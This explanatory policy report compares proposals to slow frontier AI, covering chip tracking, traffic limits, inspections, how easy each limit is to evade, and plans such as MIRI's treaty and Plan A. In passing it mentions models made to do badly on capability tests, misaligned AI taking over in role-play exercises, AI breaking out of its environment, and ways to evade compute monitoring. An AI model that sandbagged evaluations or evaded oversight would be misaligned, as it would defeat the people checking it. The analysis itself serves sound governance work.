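| Network links | Data-centre operators; internet providers between sites | How much data moves between chips | Rules that allow only inference |
| Power supply | Utilities and owners of on-site plants | How much electricity a site uses and when | Construction limits, orders to switch off |
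| Company records | AI developers | Computing jobs, code, staff messages | Compute shares, limits on AI in research, capability limits |
| Skilled staff | Their employers and the staff themselves | What people say they are working on | Research restrictions, superintelligence bans |

Buildings and power lines show how much computing a site could do, but little about what the computing is for. Enforcing rules about research therefore depends on company records and staff.

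### Finding the chips

Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, anyone with a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to declare it. To find undeclared clusters, officials would start by comparing the declarations with several years of sales records from chip designers and server builders. They could also interview the technicians who install cooling systems and run data centres.

Satellites and electricity records would help find undeclared sites. A site with 100,000 H100s uses about 140 megawatts, so it needs large transmission lines and gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect. Its owner could bury the lines, but satellites would probably spot the digging. Inspectors might also have to visit every aluminium smelter, since smelters use similar amounts of power and someone could have secretly converted one.

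Small clusters are much harder to find. The last column below gives Scher and colleagues' view:

| H100s in one place | Approximate power | Time to complete 10^24 FLOP | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 3 days | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | 9 months | May be quite difficult |
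| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | Challenging |

Smuggled chips are a particular problem because sales records do not show where they ended up. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If the world now has about 50 million H100-equivalents, even a search that found 99.9% of them would miss 50,000. Someone who gathered those in one place could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in two months.

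Chips could also help verify their location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years. H100s already have suitable security hardware, but their owners could refuse to install the software. Barnett would therefore require new chips to stop working unless their location could be verified.

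### Registering chips and gathering them in monitored sites

Under the treaty, each country would have 120 days to move all clusters above the limit into declared sites and submit a register of their chips. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had overseen their destruction, since someone might repair them. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

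In 120 days, 100,000 undeclared H100s could complete about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Scher and colleagues mention a staged alternative that would give the largest data centres only ten days, enough for about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

If a country suspected that another was hiding a site, it could request a challenge inspection. Once the treaty's executive council approved, the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime, so removing 10,000 chips unnoticed would be nearly impossible. However, the council would decide by consensus and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory, although a refusal would look suspicious. Military data centres would be an obvious source of conflict. The treaty would let sensitive sites rely more on automated monitoring and admit fewer foreign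 inspectors, which would make them a good place to cheat.

A register of owners does not show who rents the chips. Cloud providers already record customers' chip-hours for billing, and they can cut off anyone who breaks the rules. But if a customer divides a training run among several providers, each sees only its own part. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an analysis in which a run of 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP could appear as 58 separate runs of 10^22. To detect this, providers would have to verify their customers' identities and share records. The United States began to require some of this in 2023, when President Biden ordered cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

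### Sixteen chips outside the monitored sites

The 16-chip limit is a compromise between what might be dangerous and what inspectors could hope to find. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second each, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second. To reach 10^22 FLOP, where the treaty begins to require approval, they need

10^22 / (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days.

Reaching the prohibited level of 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, about five years. Scher and colleagues calculate shorter times, about a week and two years respectively, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of the chips' maximum speed.

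Pooling chips from many sites would shorten training. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s, which would have cost about $50 million in total in 2025, could reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days if the slow connections between them did not reduce their speed. About 500 clusters could reach 10^26 in a year. Under the treaty, chips that work together count as one cluster, however far apart they are, so this would be illegal. But inspectors would still have to discover it, and no single site would look unusual.

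In practice, slow connections hold training back. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, but it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. The treaty also limits the memory of an unmonitored cluster to 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so one cluster could hold a model with about 80 billion parameters. A larger model would have to be spread over several clusters, which would need to communicate much more.

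Barnett suggests that if pooling became practical, governments could tighten the memory limit, allow fewer chips outside monitored sites, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or give the job to intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues also consider a limit of eight H100-equivalents. A lower limit would force a secret project to use more sites, but inspectors would have many more owners to check.

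### Telling training from inference

Once the chips are in monitored sites, inspectors have to find out what the chips are used for. Pretraining spreads many copies of a model over a data centre, and after each batch the copies exchange the adjustments each has calculated for the model. Copies that only answer customers' questions (inference) don't need to communicate with each other. A limit on traffic between groups of chips could therefore block most large pretraining runs and leave inference almost unaffected.

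Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026), using two servers with two A100 chips each. Training produced about a gigabyte of traffic per second between the servers, while generating text produced about 10 kilobytes per second. Generating images came closest to their proposed limit of one megabyte per second, at 700 kilobytes. They also tried a training method in which the servers exchange adjustments only once every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts were still easy to detect.

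The slowdown should be greater for a large model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, would have to exchange about 1.3 terabytes of adjustments per training step. At one megabyte per second, that would take 15 days, compared with about ten seconds for a normal step. Even if adjustments were exchanged only every 500 steps, training would be more than 250 times slower than usual.

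An operator and an auditor could convert a data centre to inference only by agreeing on a traffic limit, installing monitors on every server and checking that these covered every link. They would also need an exception for loading a model onto the chips, which briefly exceeds the limit. Engineers could set up the software in a couple of weeks, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that a dishonest operator could easily fake the software's reports. Rival countries would need sealed hardware on the cables, and cameras or inspectors to check that nobody added new cables.

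Even perfect traffic limits would not stop training that fits inside one group of chips, or a company's internal use of AI for research. Reinforcement learning is a bigger gap, because most of its computing is inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* concludes that current prototypes would probably be ineffective, partly for this reason. Traffic limits would therefore work much better for capping pretraining than for halting all training.

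Inspectors could also ask for a list of every job and rerun a sample to see whether the results match. This requires more access, but *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* doubts that checking only totals, such as a model's training FLOP, would be enough. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a draft scheme by Cankaya for checking what goes on inside a rival's data centre, though many parts still need extensive work. If no method gave enough assurance, the draft treaty would require the chips to stay off.

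### What hardware can do now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness. Some appear at more than one level because they have a simple version and a more secure one:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud providers' records, measurement of power use, physical inspection, export controls, recognising training from its power and network patterns if the operator cooperates |
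| Near-term | Chip registers, identity checks on cloud customers, software that checks a chip's location, limits on network equipment in data centres |
| Needs research and development | Counters that measure FLOP on the chip, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments approve them cryptographically, network limits built into chips |

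Most of the enforcement tools that are ready to use suit a government regulating its own companies. Apart from physical inspection, the tools that two rival countries would most need to check on each other are still in development.

The "Compute Pause Button" that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose depends heavily on those unfinished tools. In the most secure version, manufacturers would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a small supervising processor. The processor would count the chip's operations and pass a receipt to the next chip, so that inspectors could add up the compute used to train a finished model. It could also stop a training run that reached the compute ceiling. The design would take several years to develop, and an international body would have to approve it and every software update.

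A simpler version, offline licensing, would give each chip an allowance of operations that an authority has to renew, like the licensed chips Aguirre describes. Al Ramiah and colleagues think software for existing chips could be ready within a year, but expect it to offer little protection against tampering. Their plan would also limit how many chips can communicate at high speed, which data centres could do in under a year by changing their equipment. It also includes "model locking", which encrypts a model's parameters so that other machines cannot run it without permission. Locking needs one to five years of research and would not stop the developer from using the model internally.

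A state could attack these protections in a laboratory, but opening thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers a hidden flaw added during design or manufacture a more serious threat. It argues that protection does not have to be perfect if tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find. The political problems may be harder to solve than the engineering ones, because whoever issued the licences could switch off another country's computing.

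The new chip controls would also take years to introduce. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, plus four years until enough chips have them. If manufacturers started today, enough chips would have the controls between mid-2032 and late 2034. A slowdown that began by 2030, as the AI Futures Project's timeline suggests, would have to rely on older methods. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives a more optimistic estimate for equipment installed around the chips. It finds that, even on pessimistic assumptions, countries could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort.

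### Inspectors inside the companies

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that a slowdown could be enforced without new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies, question staff, visit data centres and read code, messages and job records. They could then enforce rules as specific as a ban on letting AI agents start training runs. They would look for hidden projects by comparing chipmakers' sales with the computing power companies had declared.

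Inspections would let each country learn the other's trade secrets, and the country that was behind would gain more. AI Frontiers replies that spies can steal these secrets anyway. That is partly true, but stealing takes time and may fail, whereas inspectors would see the newest methods immediately and legally. Inspectors would see only the companies they knew about, so a state could move its best researchers to a secret laboratory, though their disappearance from public work might be the best clue that it had done so.

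### How the chokepoints weaken

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and how easily they could regain it. A country that refused inspections could later accept them, and engineers could repair a defeated monitoring system. Chips that have spread to many small owners would be difficult to gather again, and better training methods are almost impossible to take back once researchers know them.

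Barnett also considers the creation of a dangerous model almost irreversible. Its developer could delete it but could not prove to other countries that no copies remained. The best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a single disk. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to monitor inference as well.

Weaknesses in enforcement can compound, because every untracked chip becomes more useful when training methods improve or chips become easier to pool. If training efficiency rises sixfold a year, a run that would take 16 H100s five years today would take them about ten months after one year, 50 days after two and eight days after three. To keep unmonitored clusters as weak as they are now, the limit would have to fall to fewer than three chips after one year and less than half a chip after two.

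Barnett would keep most AI computing power in large data centres by encouraging small customers to rent chips instead of buying them, and would control exports of chipmaking equipment. These steps would not slow AI much by themselves, but they would keep later limits enforceable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that the leverage from concentrated chip production could last until about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. Barnett thinks governments may pass the point of no return before they recognise it.

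### Which limits are hardest to evade?

The ratings below assume that the United States, China and their allies have all adopted the rule and that inspectors can enter declared sites with today's tools. The rows run roughly from hardest to easiest to evade:

| Limit | Visibility of a breach | Parties to police | Evasion by a company | Evasion by a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production limit | High | About ten manufacturers | Very hard | Hard, unless it has its own chip factories |
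| Data-centre limit | High | Dozens of operators | Hard | Moderate |
| Growth cap | Medium | Dozens of large sites | Moderate | Moderate |
| Training ceiling near 10^26 FLOP | Medium | Dozens of large sites | Moderate | Moderate |
| Release freeze | High | Perhaps a dozen developers | Hard | Easy |
| Licensing | High for releases, medium for training | Perhaps a dozen developers | Moderate | Easy |
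| Training ceiling of 10^24 FLOP | Low | Probably thousands of clusters | Moderate | Easy |
| Taxes and liability | Medium for taxes, low for liability | Thousands of chip owners and customers | Moderate | Easy |
| Superintelligence ban with research restrictions | Low | Tens of thousands of people | Moderate | Easy |
| Compute allocation rules | Low | Perhaps a dozen developers | Fairly easy | Easy |
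| Capability limit | Low | Perhaps a dozen developers | Easy | Easy |
| Limits on AI in AI research | Low | Perhaps a dozen developers | Easy | Easy |

Limits on chip production are the hardest to evade because a factory is nearly impossible to hide and its suppliers would notice extra production. A state with its own factories could still under-report their output. Data centres are also easy to spot, particularly during construction, but there are more of them, and a state could put smaller ones in military bases or existing industrial buildings.

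A secret run of 10^26 FLOP takes 10,000 H100s about ten months, and inspectors could probably find a site of that size. At a declared site, a company would have to disguise the run or get similar results from several smaller ones. A growth cap is slightly harder to evade because a secret project needs more chips each year to exceed it. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 1,000 chips a month. Companies would have to keep those chips in monitored sites, but a state could hide 1,000 chips much more easily than 10,000.

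A company could not break a ban on selling new models to the public without being noticed, but a state could quietly give a new model to its own agencies. Licensing is about as easy to evade as the licensed activity is to hide, except that a state can also approve its own projects. Cloud invoices make taxable compute fairly easy to see, but a company might under-report its use of its own chips, and a state could refund the tax to a company it favoured. Breaches of a duty of care often stay hidden until someone gets hurt, and a state can protect its own projects from lawsuits.

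Research restrictions cover the most people, so a company that broke them would have trouble keeping all its researchers quiet, but a state could classify the work and threaten anyone who talked. Compute allocation rules apply to few companies, but a company might break them just by entering a false label in a database, and a state laboratory could stay out of the database altogether.

A company can easily evade a capability limit if it can make its model do badly on the test. Limits on using AI for AI research are also easy to evade, because an agent improving a training method can look much like one doing ordinary programming. Breaking either rule takes no extra chips, buildings or electricity, so inspectors would have to rely only on records and staff.

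## How do the published plans combine these measures?

A training ceiling weakens as methods improve, and inspectors struggle to tell whether a company is obeying a limit on research, so a plan can use one measure to make up for the weakness of another. A plan also has to specify how long the arrangement should last, which countries adopt it first and what happens when somebody breaks the rules.

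### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI wants governments to prevent superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. Its draft treaty combines the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP with research restrictions and chip monitoring.

The United States and China would lead, because most frontier development happens there. Their executive council could later admit other powerful countries. Scher and colleagues would keep the council small so that it could change the rules quickly. They expect the two countries to persuade nearly all others to join by offering access to AI infrastructure or threatening sanctions. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If a country still worked towards superintelligence, members could take stronger action to disrupt the project.

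Governments could adopt the treaty in stages, starting with transparency and other steps to build confidence. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the full treaty does not exist yet.

They suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers would need a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment (making AI reliably do what people intend). Experts would have to agree that the methods work for superintelligence, and governments would need strong controls on misuse. A globally monitored project could then develop AI cautiously, so lifting the halt would not have to start a race.

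Some critics ask why AI could not do the alignment research itself, since a short pause might then be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level AI may be unable to solve the problem, and that more capable AI would be more dangerous to use. Others object that the treaty leaves existing chips intact, so a country that quit could quickly resume training, whereas a country without chips and factories might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues left the chips intact to preserve the benefits of today's AI, and they think that strong monitoring, backed by a willingness to act, would be enough.

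### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026) is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It presents its "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues put the chance that something like it happens at 5% to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Even if it does, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

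The plan has five main steps:

1. The United States and China declare their AI chips and help each other track down the rest. The project expects them to find about 98.5%.
2. The whole world stops training new models, but companies can keep running existing ones.
3. Training resumes under "total research transparency". Companies publish their methods and what happens in their research data centres, while customers' conversations stay private.
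4. The two governments raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate until AI matches the best human experts in the mid-2030s.
5. Development pauses at that level while large numbers of these AI systems work on alignment. Superintelligence follows in about 2040 if they succeed, and otherwise the pause continues.

*Executive summary* describes the first three steps, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains the later ones. In the scenario, training resumes in January 2030, but Larsen (2026) writes in *Plan A* that governments could wait longer if they did not yet trust the safeguards against model theft.

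Each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator. Publication would let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, which the project wants because it fears that a few executives or one president could otherwise control the only superintelligence. Life would still change very quickly during the slowdown. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036 or 2037, and a dividend from the AI economy supports everyone else.

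The project has run about a hundred role-playing exercises on how AI might develop. About ten began with the two countries agreeing in principle to something like Plan A, and Kokotajlo says these went much better on average. But in roughly two of them, players restricted compute without making research transparent. They made little progress on alignment in several years, and then a new American administration lifted the restrictions and misaligned AI took over. These exercises are weak evidence, because a player decides whether the AI is misaligned and the people who wrote the plan run them.

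### Mutually assured compute destruction

Under Plan A, companies would keep building data centres while governments held back dangerous methods. If the deal collapsed, companies could use all the extra chips for an intelligence explosion. To guard against this, the plan would let each side destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal.

New American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. In case someone hacked this system, the countries would also put their new data centres within each other's reach. The project's example is American sites in Mongolia and Chinese sites in Canada. If China moved to seize the American sites, the staff would probably destroy the chips to keep China from using them. Kokotajlo thinks such a seizure would be much less likely to start a world war than a missile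 strike near Washington.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had described a similar form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which countries sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. Plan A would instead have both sides agree in advance on how to make destruction possible and keep casualties as low as they can.

The threat is supposed to deter a sudden breakout because a country that tried one would lose the chips that made the breakout so fast. The world would have roughly as much compute as it did before the deal. Destruction would also hurt the country that ordered it, since its rival would probably retaliate. Kokotajlo considers this an advantage, because neither country would destroy data centres over a tariff, but either might do so to stop something it feared more than the economic damage.

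Tom Davidson estimates in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* how much faster an explosion could be without this safeguard. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If ten times as much compute makes an explosion *s* times as fast, then a hundred times as much makes it *s*^2 times as fast, and ten thousand times as much makes it *s*^4 times as fast. Davidson uses an *s* of about 5. Larsen's best guess is 6, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8, though his estimate is for the effect of reducing compute. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take:

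| Speed-up from ten times the compute | If the deal fails in 2033 | If it fails in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 | 6 days | 2 hours |

The shortest times are probably too short. As a commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out, some research takes a fixed time however much compute is available. An experiment that takes a week to produce a result would still take a week with more chips. But even a 30-day explosion would leave governments very little time to respond.

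### Would a country really destroy the data centres?

Davidson doubts that governments could detect a breakout and destroy the chips quickly enough. A country might disable the shutdown codes, send troops to defend its data centres, or copy its best model to a safe place before its chips were destroyed. If an intelligence explosion took 15 days, three days of hesitation would use up a fifth of the time available to stop it.

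He worries even more that a government would choose not to act. Fear of retaliation discourages countries from attacking in a nuclear standoff, but under Plan A it would discourage them from punishing a rival that broke the deal. Suppose a country would lose 30% of everything it values if it destroyed the data centres, and would lose everything if a breakout went wrong. It would destroy them only if it thought the chance of a breakout going wrong was above 30%. If its economy came to depend twice as much on AI, that threshold would rise to 60%.

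The losses could be even greater. Davidson argues that each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, because they could rebuild the data centres, and that by then these factories and robots might make up most of the physical economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate. In the scenario, it has more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040, but it would have only a tenth as much if the only chips left were those that both countries keep out of reach.

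Kokotajlo accepts that a country might go ahead in the belief that the others won't carry out their threats. He imagines an American president who, after some real progress on alignment, lets companies proceed while other governments are worried, but not enough to wreck the economy over it. He thinks this would still be safer than today's race, because everyone would have had years to study the technology and criticise the safety evidence. Publishing companies' research logs should also speed up detection, since rivals could read them as they appeared.

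This reply is weakest if a government stops publishing just as it begins a breakout. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the economy.

He would prefer to stop building chips and data centres at first and let capability rise slowly through better methods. If the deal then failed, companies would need time to build more compute. Governments could also switch to Plan A later, whereas they would find it hard to give up data centres they had already built. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but notes that nobody can uninvent a method. New kinds of AI may also break existing safety techniques, while extra compute could make it possible to use a safer method that needs ten times as many chips.

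### ControlAI's A Narrow Path and Aguirre's Keep the Future Human

*A Narrow Path*, which ControlAI published in October 2024 and has since revised, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, in three phases. First, governments would pass national laws against superintelligence, against AI that improves other AI, and against AI that can break out of its environment. Developers would need licences, and compute thresholds would help limit how generally capable their systems became. Next, a treaty would create an international commission and a shared laboratory, to keep rivalry between countries from undermining the national laws. Finally, scientists would work out how to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

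In Keep the Future Human, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes that governments prohibit runaway development towards superintelligence through international agreements, since a company could escape a national ban by moving abroad. Individual countries could manage the powerful general AI that already exists. His caps on the total compute behind an AI system and on its speed would enforce the prohibition, and liability and safety rules would cover less dangerous systems.

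### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei's plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order. The first is embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has already committed to. In the second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree, with help from their governments, on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress. In the third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

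The acceleration of AI research and the July attack on Hugging Face convinced him that companies had to slow down. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe building AI safely was impossible.

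In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted Amodei's call to slow down with the doubling of Anthropic's own development speed. The doubling is consistent with his argument, since the acceleration is what worries him.

The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* criticises an essay that Amodei published in June. It argues that a coalition of democracies cannot govern a worldwide danger, and recommends a United Nations process to work out how to verify rules on frontier AI. A body with support beyond any single coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. The third step of Amodei's September plan partly addresses this criticism, but the plan still relies on the United States and its allies to lead.

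### The plans side by side

| | MIRI's draft agreement | Plan A | A Narrow Path | Keep the Future Human | Amodei's three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Training runs and research | Capability and the use of dangerous methods | Superintelligence, AI that improves AI, general capability | Compute behind an AI system and its speed | Rate of progress |
| Numerical limit | 10^24 FLOP | None; the ceiling moves | Several compute thresholds | 10^27 FLOP; 10^20 FLOP per second | None |
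| Who acts | United States and China, then others | United States and China, then others | National governments, then an international commission | National governments and an international agency | Companies, democracies, then other governments |
| What starts it | A treaty, possibly in stages | A deal, in 2029 in the scenario | National laws | Laws and agreements on the caps | Anthropic's commitment in September 2026 |
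| What ends it | Proven alignment methods and other safeguards | Solved alignment, in 2040 in the scenario | A safe way to build powerful AI, after about 20 years | No end date; caps can rise if developers prove safety | No stated end |
| What stays allowed | Existing models, small training runs, specialised AI | Existing models, then rising capability up to top experts | Licensed AI below the thresholds | AI below the caps, under safety and liability rules | Continued training and release |
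| What it leaves open | Who decides that alignment methods work well enough | How governments settle disputes over borderline methods | How to measure general capability directly | When and how fast the caps should change | How fast is too fast |

### Should capability keep rising?

MIRI would halt frontier AI development because nobody can reliably predict which model will be the first dangerous one. A long halt makes sense if alignment is very difficult and a treaty can last.

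The AI Futures Project is less confident that a treaty can last. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, points out that the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran after barely two years. A hidden project with 1.5% of the world's chips would also keep working during a halt. The AI Futures Project estimates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, so Plan A aims to finish the essential safety work before then.

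Kokotajlo adds that if progress continues in the open, governments can adjust its speed to stay ahead of a hidden rival, though they would have to be careful because the rival might steal their advances. He also argues that if a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, as some people think, today's companies could do it in months with their far larger stocks of chips, which would make the present race more dangerous too.

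Amodei expects less from governments and more from careful development. If developers can solve alignment with an extra year or two, a halt of several decades would delay medical advances for little benefit. But his plan does not gain enough time if the problem takes ten years. Both possibilities are plausible, so the choice between his plan and a long halt depends partly on whether it seems worse to delay medical advances unnecessarily or to have too little time to solve alignment.

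### Should companies publish their research?

MIRI's treaty and Plan A differ most on research. The treaty would forbid frontier research because one efficient method could let a hidden project succeed with very few chips. Plan A would allow much of that research and make companies publish it. Governments would then decide which methods companies could use.

Kokotajlo distrusts ordinary auditors, who might visit only once a month or mistake dangerous training for harmless safety research. If the research were public, competitors would have the expertise and the motive to point out the danger. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* similarly argues that people could learn which research is scary and stop doing it. Voters could also see what values a company was giving its AI, which matters if the main fear is that its owners will abuse their power.

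A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that researchers might publish an algorithm that made AI superhuman on modest hardware. The reader wanted American and Chinese officials to watch the laboratories, and advanced knowledge to be limited to people with security clearances. One of the plan's authors replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stricter rules if politicians would support them. Another commenter pointed out that secrecy would not solve the problem if both governments knew the algorithm, because each could still use it without telling the other.

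### Which country should go first?

MIRI centres its plan on an international agreement because it expects an American halt alone to gain little time. Kokotajlo thinks such a halt would slow Chinese developers too, because they depend heavily on American ideas, some public and others leaked or stolen.

Kokotajlo now thinks Plan A should have begun with American regulation. The writer Richard Ngo had argued that domestic concerns might shape AI policy more than rivalry with China does, and Kokotajlo largely agrees. A country that already restricts its own companies can negotiate more convincingly. As a first step, he tentatively suggests that companies spend 80% of their compute budgets on serving customers and 20% on research and training. He guesses this might slow progress by 25% to 50%.

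Amodei also starts with domestic measures but wants to keep export controls on chips to China. Kokotajlo would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them, because smuggling makes a later deal harder. If the Chinese government doesn't know where all the country's chips are, it cannot prove to the United States that none are being used in a secret project.

Plan A could strengthen China. Davidson notes that China would nearly catch up in chips and methods, and fears it could win a race if the deal then broke down. Kokotajlo replies that the United States keeps its lead in compute throughout the scenario. But that lead shrinks from ten times as much compute as China before the deal to less than twice as much by 2040.

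No government has adopted any of these plans. The voluntary White House accord of September encourages steps similar to embedded evaluation, according to Amodei. The White House and China have also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could become a small first step towards the transparency that MIRI and the AI Futures Project want.

Both projects would eventually need officials whose technical judgments other countries could trust. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the US government's AI safety centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Foreign governments have less reason to rely on the centre's findings if politicians can influence them.

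### A company with a tenfold better method

Suppose a company discovers how to train a frontier model with 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. Training efficiency has recently improved about sixfold a year, so this is 15 months of progress at once.

Under MIRI's treaty, the research that led to the discovery would probably have been illegal. The training run would also be illegal because it is still ten times over the ceiling. The company would need inspectors' approval to use the method in a smaller run. But if the method leaked, small unmonitored clusters would become more dangerous. Sixteen H100s could do in six months what now takes them five years, so the council might have to reduce the number of chips allowed without monitoring to one or two.

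Under Plan A, everyone could read about the method. Kokotajlo discusses a similar case, in which a Chinese company finds a way for AI to learn continuously that also breaks existing safety techniques. The Chinese regulator would first decide whether to allow the method. If it did, the United States could object, impose tariffs or, in an extreme case, destroy the data centres. If both governments banned the method, a hidden project could still use it. With 1.5% of the world's chips, that project could do as much training as one using the old method could do with 15%. The open projects might then have to speed up, which would defeat the purpose of the ban.

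*A Narrow Path* would treat the discovery of the method as illegal if an AI system made it by improving other AI. If people made the discovery, regulators could lower the compute thresholds by a factor of ten, provided they learned about it in time.

Aguirre's caps would let the company use the method immediately. With 10^27 FLOP, it could train a model that would previously have taken 10^28. It could also match the old frontier model with a run just under 10^25 FLOP, where the reporting requirement begins. The international agency could lower both numbers, but the company would not have to publish the method, so the agency might not know that it needed to.

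Amodei's first step would let evaluators inside the company find out about the method and warn the public if safety work was falling behind, but they could not stop the training run. A speed limit under the second step might stop it, if the limit applied to gains in capability as well as compute. If the discovery came from a start-up with no embedded evaluators, its customers might be the first outsiders to notice.
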